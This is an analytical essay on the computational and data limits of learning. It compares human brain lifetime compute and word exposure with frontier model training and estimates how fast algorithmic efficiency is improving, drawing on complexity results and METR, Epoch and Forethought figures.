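Someone who heard speech for 16 hours a day for 20 years, at 150 words a minute, would hear about a billion words, or 6 gigabytes of text. The best Parameter Golf models encode web text at about one bit per byte. If speech is similar, those words contain at most about 6×10^9 bits, while Byrnes's lower estimate of what an adult knows is 10^11 bits. No algorithm could extract the difference from the words, however much computation it used. Either people get most of their knowledge from other sources, such as sight, or the estimate is too high.

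Random examples also limit how fast errors can fall. Someone who estimates how often a coin lands heads will typically be off by about 0.5 percentage points after 10,000 flips and 0.05 after a million, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much data. Rare cases are a separate problem. A situation that comes up once in a million examples will be missing from a million random examples 37% of the time. (The measured rates at which language models improve with data describe particular training methods and aren't limits of this kind.)

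Learners that choose their own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a machine answers "no" below some unknown setting between one and a million, and "yes" from there on. A learner that halves the range with each question finds the setting in 20 questions, but one that sees random settings needs on the order of a million. Twenty is also the minimum, since each answer supplies at most one bit and picking out one of a million settings takes log₂ 10^6 ≈ 20 bits.

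AlphaZero learned superhuman chess without being given any games. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. AlphaZero had all the information at the start and needed only the computation to use it.

### Learning a hidden parity

Parity learning is the best-studied case in which learning takes little information but a lot of computation. Suppose a panel has n switches and a lamp, and the lamp is lit whenever an odd number of switches in some hidden subset are on. The learner sees random settings of the switches, each with the state of the lamp, and has to find the subset.

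This is easy if the lamp works properly. If it is lit when switches 1, 3 and 4 are on, and dark when only 1 and 3 are on, switch 4 must belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, combines examples like this until it has isolated every switch. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) gives the number of random examples needed as n + 1. (For 100 switches, 101 examples are actually enough only about 58% of the time, but 110 are enough more than 99.9% of the time.)

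Now suppose the lamp shows the wrong state one time in ten. Each example still supplies about half a bit, so finding the right subset of the 100 switches takes at least 188 examples. With a few hundred examples, someone with unlimited time could test every subset and keep the one that fits best. But there are 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30, which is a million times the number of operations in the lifetime anchor.

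Gaussian elimination no longer works, because errors build up when it combines examples. If each example is right with probability ½ + ε, a combination of t examples is right with probability

½ + ½(2ε)^t.

With ε = 0.4, a single example is right 90% of the time, and a combination of eight examples is right 58% of the time. Gaussian elimination would combine about 50 examples, and the result would be right 50.0007% of the time.

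Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a better method in 2003, which combines far fewer examples but needs a huge supply of them. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, explain how it works. For 100 switches, it could go like this:

1. Divide the switches into four blocks of 25.
2. Group together all examples that have the same settings in the last block.
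3. In each group, pick one example and combine it with each of the others. The identical settings cancel, so every switch in the last block is now off.
4. Do the same for two more blocks. Among the examples that remain, look for ones in which only a single switch is on.
5. Count each of these as a vote on whether that switch belongs to the subset, and go with the majority.

Three rounds combine at most eight examples into each vote, so each vote is right 58% of the time, and several hundred votes are enough. But a block of 25 switches has 34 million possible settings, so one vote on a given switch takes more than 100 million examples. The total is roughly 10^11 examples, even though a few hundred contain all the necessary information.

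In general, the method takes roughly 2^(n/log n) steps, ignoring a constant factor in the exponent, and about as many examples. A 2005 variant needs only slightly more than n examples because it combines them into new ones, but it takes longer. Kothari and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that these two results were still the best after more than 20 years.

That doesn't prove that nothing faster exists. Anyone can quickly check a proposed subset against the examples, so a proof that noisy parity has no fast solution would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that he now feels such a proof "is not far". He also expects AI to find algorithms that break some of the encryption in use today, though he doesn't know which systems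 are at risk. Cryptographers have built some encryption on the assumption that noisy parity is hard.

Partial proofs can also mislead, because a limit on one large family of methods may not apply to the next method someone invents. Kothari and colleagues studied the related task of certifying that no subset fits random lamp readings much better than chance. They proved that sum-of-squares, a powerful general technique, needs something like 2^n steps on one version of this task. Their own algorithm, adapted from the 2003 method, takes only about 2^(n/log n) steps.

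### How much memory a learner needs

*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, the number of switches, even when the lamp never fails. For 1,000 switches, that threshold is 40,000 bits, although the answer takes up only 1,000. A version of Gaussian elimination avoids the exponential growth with about n²/4 bits, or 250,000 in this example.

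Raz first considers learners whose memory always holds a set of equations about the hidden subset. To make real progress, such a learner must reach a set of about n/5 equations. Each random example has an exponentially small chance of bringing it closer to any particular set of that size, and it needs a number of these helpful examples proportional to n. The probability of reaching that particular set is therefore about 2^(-cn²), where c is a constant. To have a reasonable chance of reaching any such set, the learner needs about 2^(cn²) memory states, which takes cn² bits. Most of the proof shows that every other learner behaves approximately like one of these.

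This works because a learner in Raz's model can't go back to an example unless it has stored it. Raz notes that for ordinary computation, where the input stays available, nobody had proved even that some comparable problem takes n² steps when the program has very little memory. Going through the same data a few times doesn't help much. Earlier work had established a limit of about n^1.5 bits for learners that see the data twice, and *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) raises it to the order of n² for any fixed number of passes.

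The theorem is strong, but the amounts of memory it involves are small. A 286 with 16 megabytes could store the equations for a parity of about 23,000 switches, a problem nobody could solve in their head. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's claim that a 286 could run a human-level mind.

### Evolution as a learner

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. A genome in his model encodes a rule for responding to conditions, such as which proteins to make when certain chemicals are present. Each set of conditions has an ideal response, and an organism's fitness depends on how often it gives that response. A limited number of mutations occur in each generation, and selection favors those that raise average fitness, without any information about which responses were wrong.

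Valiant calls a type of rule evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially. He proved that rules such as "respond if all of these chemicals are present" are evolvable when every combination of chemicals is equally likely, and that parities are not. Parities fail because an organism with the wrong subset of switches predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one switch. No mutation does better than any other until one produces the exact subset. Ordinary neural-network training has similar trouble with large parities, because small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error.

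But evolution can produce learners that solve problems evolution can't. People, for example, can learn Gaussian elimination and use it to find the subset on paper, at least if the lamp works properly. A proof that the brain's learning algorithm is evolvable would also largely answer Shulman and Bostrom's worry that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Nobody has such a proof, because Valiant's definition requires an exact statement of the ideal response, which nobody can write down for a brain.

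### Structure that a limited learner can find

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, takes both information and computation into account. Given a source of data and a time limit, consider every program that can predict the data within that limit, and choose the one that minimizes

(length of the program) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions).

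The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the randomness that remains for a learner with that time limit. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that always gives heads a 50% chance predicts them as well as any program can.

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 updates. Each update changes every cell according to a rule that depends on its own state and its two neighbors'. Rules 15, 30 and 54 can each be written in eight bits. The model soon learned rule 15, which makes simple repeating patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, whose results looked random to the model. On rule 54 it kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

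Rule 54 also shows how more computation can make a program shorter. Models that predicted the final row directly learned more about the patterns that form and how they collide as their training computation increased, and the epiplexity rose. Other models could work through the intermediate rows. They did worse at first, but past a certain amount of computation they suddenly did better and had a much shorter description, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Finzi and colleagues think it is uncommon for more computation to shorten the description this way, and that it usually reveals more structure in natural data.

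The order of the data can matter as well. Finzi and colleagues wrote out chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Position-first games were harder for models to predict, but models learned more structure from them. Models solved chess puzzles about equally well either way, but those trained on position-first games were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

In a comparison that allowed 6×10^18 FLOP for each kind of data, web text had the most epiplexity, chess had less and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random detail. This may help explain why training on text gives models a wider range of abilities than training on images, though epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for anything else.

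The theorems are much weaker than these measurements of particular networks. Finzi and colleagues prove that if functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some sources of data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. At that minimum rate, doubling the data would add only a constant number of bits, far slower than the growth they see in natural data. The proof doesn't identify any such source.

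### A proved minimum for matrix multiplication

Mathematicians can sometimes prove much more about a task with an exact definition. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix takes about n^2.81 multiplications, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81.

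The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. By the summer of 2026, researchers had proved that ω is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2. In October, OpenAI used AI to prove that it is at most 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an independent proof that constructs an explicit algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

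Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster method would allow a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different, to be compressed repeatedly until it was smaller than another theorem allows. The result also implies that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n, even if additions are not counted.

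| Two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Textbook method | 10^12 |
| Strassen's method | 1.7×10^11 |
| Proved minimum | 5×10^8 |

The minimum is 2,000 times below the textbook method at this size, which is typical of a large language model. That leaves room for an improvement even larger than the 1,000-fold reduction in training computation that Byrnes forecasts. But no known method comes close to the minimum on matrices this small. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constant factor in its running time is enormous. If that factor were 10^12, for example, a method that took 10^12 × n^(9/4) steps would be faster than the textbook method only when n was above 10^16, and a matrix of that size has 10^32 entries.

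The minimum wouldn't constrain AI developers even if they could reach it, because it applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. A network can use approximate arithmetic, set most entries to zero, or have a design that needs fewer multiplications. The minimum also covers only methods that build the answer from arithmetic operations. Bill Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved the same bound for circuits that work on individual bits, as computers do.

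### Why human-level ability has no such minimum

Research on how fast matrices can be multiplied has taken more than 50 years, even though the definition of matrix multiplication fits on one line. Aaronson says he never expected a proof that ω, the exponent in the best possible running time, is above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. Nobody has formally defined success at tasks like Carlsmith's, such as reviewing a paper, so for human-level ability there isn't even a statement to prove.

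A formal definition would solve only part of the problem. The exponent 9/4 describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, but human brains are all roughly the same size and papers are limited in length. A giant look-up table would also get around almost any limit on running time alone, so a useful theorem would have to limit a program's length and running time together.

For now, about the only lower bound anyone can prove on the computation needed to review a paper is the number of steps needed to read it. A paper of 10,000 words has about 5×10^5 bits, so reading it takes roughly that many steps. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for the week that Carlsmith allows uses 6×10^20 FLOP, about 10^15 times as much. A 286 could execute more than 10^12 instructions in that week, which is also far above the proven minimum.

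## How far today's training is from the brain's efficiency

Since there is no useful proven minimum, the best yardstick for training is the human brain, which by the lifetime anchor reaches adult ability on about 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's training, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, took about 5×10^26. So

5×10^26 / 10^24 = 500,

or 2.7 orders of magnitude.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, a run in December 2026 would use about 5×10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes. But Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most 100 lifetimes. The figure for the brain is even less certain. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for a lifetime is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so Grok 4 could have used from 5 to 50,000 times as much.

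Some capable models come much closer to a single lifetime. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the standard approximation its training took

6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP,

or about three lifetimes.

### Thousands of times more words

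The gap in data is larger. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Someone who hears speech all day for 20 years hears about a billion words. The organizers of BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on little text, estimate that children learn their language from fewer than 100 million. By these figures, the model learned from 12,000 to 120,000 times as many words as a person does.

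Children also learn from what they see. By a common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10^7 bits a second, so the two eyes send about a petabyte in 20 years of waking hours, or 14 times as much data as Llama's training text. But much of that data is repetitive, and people blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

BabyLM contestants may train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The text includes a lot of transcribed speech and children's books. Some of the tests ask which of two sentences is grammatical. In 2023, the winning entry scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words, so 100 million words seem to be enough to learn grammar well. They aren't enough to learn physics or programming, which the contest doesn't test. Many entrants tried training on easy text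 first, as parents do with children, but this mostly didn't help.

The good results also took a lot of computation. The organizers found a strong relationship between training computation and average score across the 31 entries of 2024. From 2025, they limited training to ten passes through the text.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, investigated how far extra computation can replace data. They trained larger models for more passes over the same 200 million tokens of text, until the models began to memorize it. They delayed this by strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters toward zero, and the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further.

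Extrapolated to unlimited computation, these methods need an estimated 5.17 times less data than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. A single model one-eighth the size of the averaged group can keep 83% of the benefit of averaging, but producing it requires training the whole group first.

A fivefold saving is 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the gap between Llama and a person is four to five. So even with unlimited computation, these methods would close only a small part of that gap, whereas the brain needs both little data and little computation. This is some of the best evidence for Byrnes's view that present methods lack something important. But it doesn't show that what they lack is a short learning algorithm, because Zador could reply that children learn quickly thanks to the structure they are born with.

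### What today's models can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. It measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

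This doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers or new hires, and would probably be faster at their own jobs. The tasks are also neater than most real work, and models do worse on messy ones. In other fields, time horizons may differ by several orders of magnitude.

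The measurements have some statistical problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

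AI looks less capable in companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, in which no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

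A few hundred lifetimes of computation now produce a system that beats skilled people at some day-long tasks but would still do an employee's job poorly. If it took ten times as much training to produce a model that could do everything a person can, the real gap would be 3.7 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7.

### Why the ratio can mislead

The gap may also be smaller than the ratio suggests, because a model learns far more subjects than any person. Someone reading 250 words a minute, 16 hours a day, would need about 137,000 years to read the 12 trillion words Llama was trained on. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much of a certain kind of information as a person. If the same is true of Grok 4, it used only about five times as much computation as a brain for each thing it learned. But it may not have needed to learn so much to reach its present level, and Karpathy suspects that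 so much memorization even hinders models.

The brain also has a head start, because the 10^24 FLOP exclude the computation that evolution used to shape its structure. But models have one too, from researchers' designs and human-written text.

A developer can also train one model and run a million copies, whereas raising a million engineers takes a million lifetimes of computation, or 10^30 FLOP. If training takes 5×10^26 FLOP, each copy's share is 5×10^20 FLOP, 2,000 times less than one person's. Copying gives companies a very good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make the learning algorithm more efficient.

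### How fast the gap is closing

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to predict text at a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is an improvement of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold a year,

though the uncertainty in their estimate allows anything from 1.8 to 5.3. The 3.0-fold rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses is about the same. If it continues, training a model as good as Grok 4 will take only 10^24 FLOP after

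log 500 / log 3 ≈ 5.7 years,

or in early 2031. That wouldn't make training as efficient as the brain unless Grok 4 is as capable as a person.

Progress may have sped up recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its finding of no strong diminishing returns so far. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up.

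Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations. The doubling also covers all progress in capabilities, and Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, so we can't tell how much faster algorithms are improving. If algorithms now improved threefold every six months, the 5.7 years would fall to less than three.

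### Why prices fall even faster

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured how the price of using AI has changed. For each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter, or

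1 / (1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 13-fold a year.

This is much faster than the threefold improvement in training, but it measures the price of using a model rather than the computation needed to produce one. A developer can often lower that price by using more computation in training. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Training a model with a quarter as many parameters on ten times as many tokens takes 3×10^24 FLOP. If the smaller model reaches the same score, the developer has used 2.5 times as much computation in training to cut the computation per answer to a quarter.

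Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A reader added that investors may be paying for part of the fall, since AI companies have sold their services at a loss.

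*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, it considers only open models, where competition keeps profits low, and divides out the falling price of hardware, which leaves about threefold a year. This estimate happens to match the rate for training, although it concerns the efficiency of running a model. The 13-fold figure is therefore no reason to think that the gap in training is closing 13-fold a year.

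### Improvements that need scale

Even the threefold rate may apply only to large models. For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team added well-known improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much more computation the model would have needed to reach the same accuracy without them. Three of the improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5: layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a reasonable range; a better way of representing word order; and a faster way of computing the Transformer's central step.

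Other improvements do little or nothing at that size. Multi-query attention, for instance, reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had plenty of memory, so its value became clear only later. Josephson estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain or more at large scale, and that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of all gains.

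The 99% figure is a confusing way to divide gains that multiply. If the Transformer contributes a factor of 50 and the small-scale improvements a factor of 3.5, the total gain is a factor of 175, and without the Transformer only 2% of that would remain. But measured in orders of magnitude, the small-scale improvements contribute about a quarter of the total. Josephson's team also sorted improvements into the two kinds partly by reading other papers, and nearly all the ones that need scale were the Transformer and its descendants, so the pattern depends heavily on a single invention.

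Gundlach and colleagues, whose comparison of the LSTM and the Transformer showed the same effect, also tried to explain an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. When they tested innovations from that period in small models and added estimates from other papers, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. They could explain 6,930-fold once they took scale into account, and most of that came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

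| Gain from 2012 to 2023 | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| At the scale of leading models | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| In small models | Under 100-fold | Under 1.5-fold |

A program that takes little compute to train can still take a lot to find, which is a problem for anyone searching on a small machine. Byrnes's forecast implies a training run of about 2.5×10^21 FLOP, which would keep one graphics card busy for a year. A researcher with that card can't spend a year on each idea, so most tests would last perhaps an hour. If the right method outperforms the alternatives only after months of training, the researcher will probably discard it.

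Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, for example by training a new method at four sizes and seeing whether its advantage grows. This would have worked for the Transformer, whose growing advantage over the LSTM was already visible in Gundlach and colleagues' small models. Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than an independent researcher has.

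The slow progress in small models is also some evidence against the short-program view. A method that reaches human level on 2.5×10^21 FLOP should give impressive results with a hundredth of that, and many people have enough compute to test ideas at that scale. But most of them have been trying to improve language models, and may not have explored the kind of approach Byrnes expects to work.

### Is there room for another 12 orders of magnitude?

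In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that better software could eventually increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train, 5 orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for data and algorithms better than the brain's, a range it credits to Davidson and Houlden. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

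The assumed 10^29 is much too high for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available in November 2026, but if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they won't reach 10^29 until late 2028.

| Training run | FLOP | Orders above a lifetime | With 4 to 10 added | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's assumption for GPT-6 | 10^29 | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| Fivefold yearly growth to December 2026 | 5×10^27 | 3.7 | 7.7 to 13.7 | 10.7 |
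| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 9.7 |
| Most Claude models of 2026, at most | 10^26 | 2 | 6 to 12 | 9 |

The best public figure therefore lowers the midpoint from 12 to about 10. It doesn't change where Forethought thinks the limit is, since the 4 to 10 orders start from the brain. They imply that human-level training could take as little as

10^24 / 10^4 = 10^20 FLOP, or even 10^24 / 10^10 = 10^14 FLOP.

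An RTX 4090 would take two weeks for the first computation and just over a second for the other. A brain performs 10^14 FLOP in a tenth of a second.

The lower figure, 10^14 FLOP, is very hard to believe. With a billion words of text, the standard approximation allows a network of only about 17,000 parameters. Even if a million words were enough, the network could have only 17 million parameters, which would store about 4 megabytes of facts. A network that used only a few of its parameters for each word could be larger, but it would still have very little computation for anything it had to learn. At 10^20 FLOP, the same formula allows a billion words and 17 billion parameters, which is an ordinary size for a language model.

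Forethought's first reason for expecting to beat the brain is that the brain is "severely undertrained", meaning that it has too little experience for its size. For language models, DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 gives a way to estimate what that costs. It found that the part of a model's error that training can remove is about

406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 10^14 synapses and a billion words, the brain's two terms are 0.007 and 1.24, so nearly all the error comes from lack of data. A network with 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens would have the same total. Training it would take 1.3×10^19 FLOP, compared with 6×10^23 for the brain by the same approximation, a saving of 4.7 orders of magnitude.

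But this would mean that a network less than half the size of nanochat could match a person after about a third of the computation in nanochat's four-hour run. Nanochat can barely hold a conversation after the full run. Brains learn much more from each word than language models do, so the formula doesn't describe them and can't be used to estimate how undertrained they are.

Another reason is that people spend little of their time on focused academic learning. Six hours a day, 200 days a year, for 15 years comes to 18,000 hours, or about 15% of the waking hours in the first 20 years. Removing the other waking hours would reduce the total by less than a factor of ten. It would also remove much of what children learn about objects, other people and everyday language, which schoolwork depends on.

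Forethought also argues that evolution is a blind search under biological constraints, and that people differ a lot in ability. The second point is a good one. Brains vary only about twofold in size, so large differences in how fast people learn must come mostly from something other than the amount of computation. A typical brain is therefore probably not the best possible learner, but room for a tenfold improvement would be enough to explain these differences.

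Machines that beat people at a task don't necessarily learn it more efficiently. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself to master chess, far more than any person could play.

### If the brain is near the best possible

Someone who thinks the brain is already close to the best learner would drop Forethought's second part, leaving 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. The low end comes from comparing a 10^26-FLOP Claude model with Cannell's figure of 10^25 operations for a human lifetime, and the high end from comparing Grok 4 with the lifetime anchor. Cannell argues that present methods are already near the best, which supports this view.

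This estimate is based on a working example, the brain, while Forethought's larger one isn't. The possible efficiency gain could still be smaller than this estimate. If a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, training some of today's models already takes no more computation than a brain uses in a lifetime. The gain could also be larger, because the brain evolved to keep an animal alive, using 20 watts and slow neurons, and a learner built for science could avoid many of those constraints.

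Improving training to a few orders of magnitude beyond the brain's efficiency seems plausible, but the case for ten is mostly guesswork. If efficiency triples each year, 1 to 3 orders of improvement would take only about two to six years, while the recomputed midpoint of 9.7 would take 20. If algorithms are still improving that fast in the mid-2030s, the sceptical estimate of 1 to 3 orders will be hard to defend.
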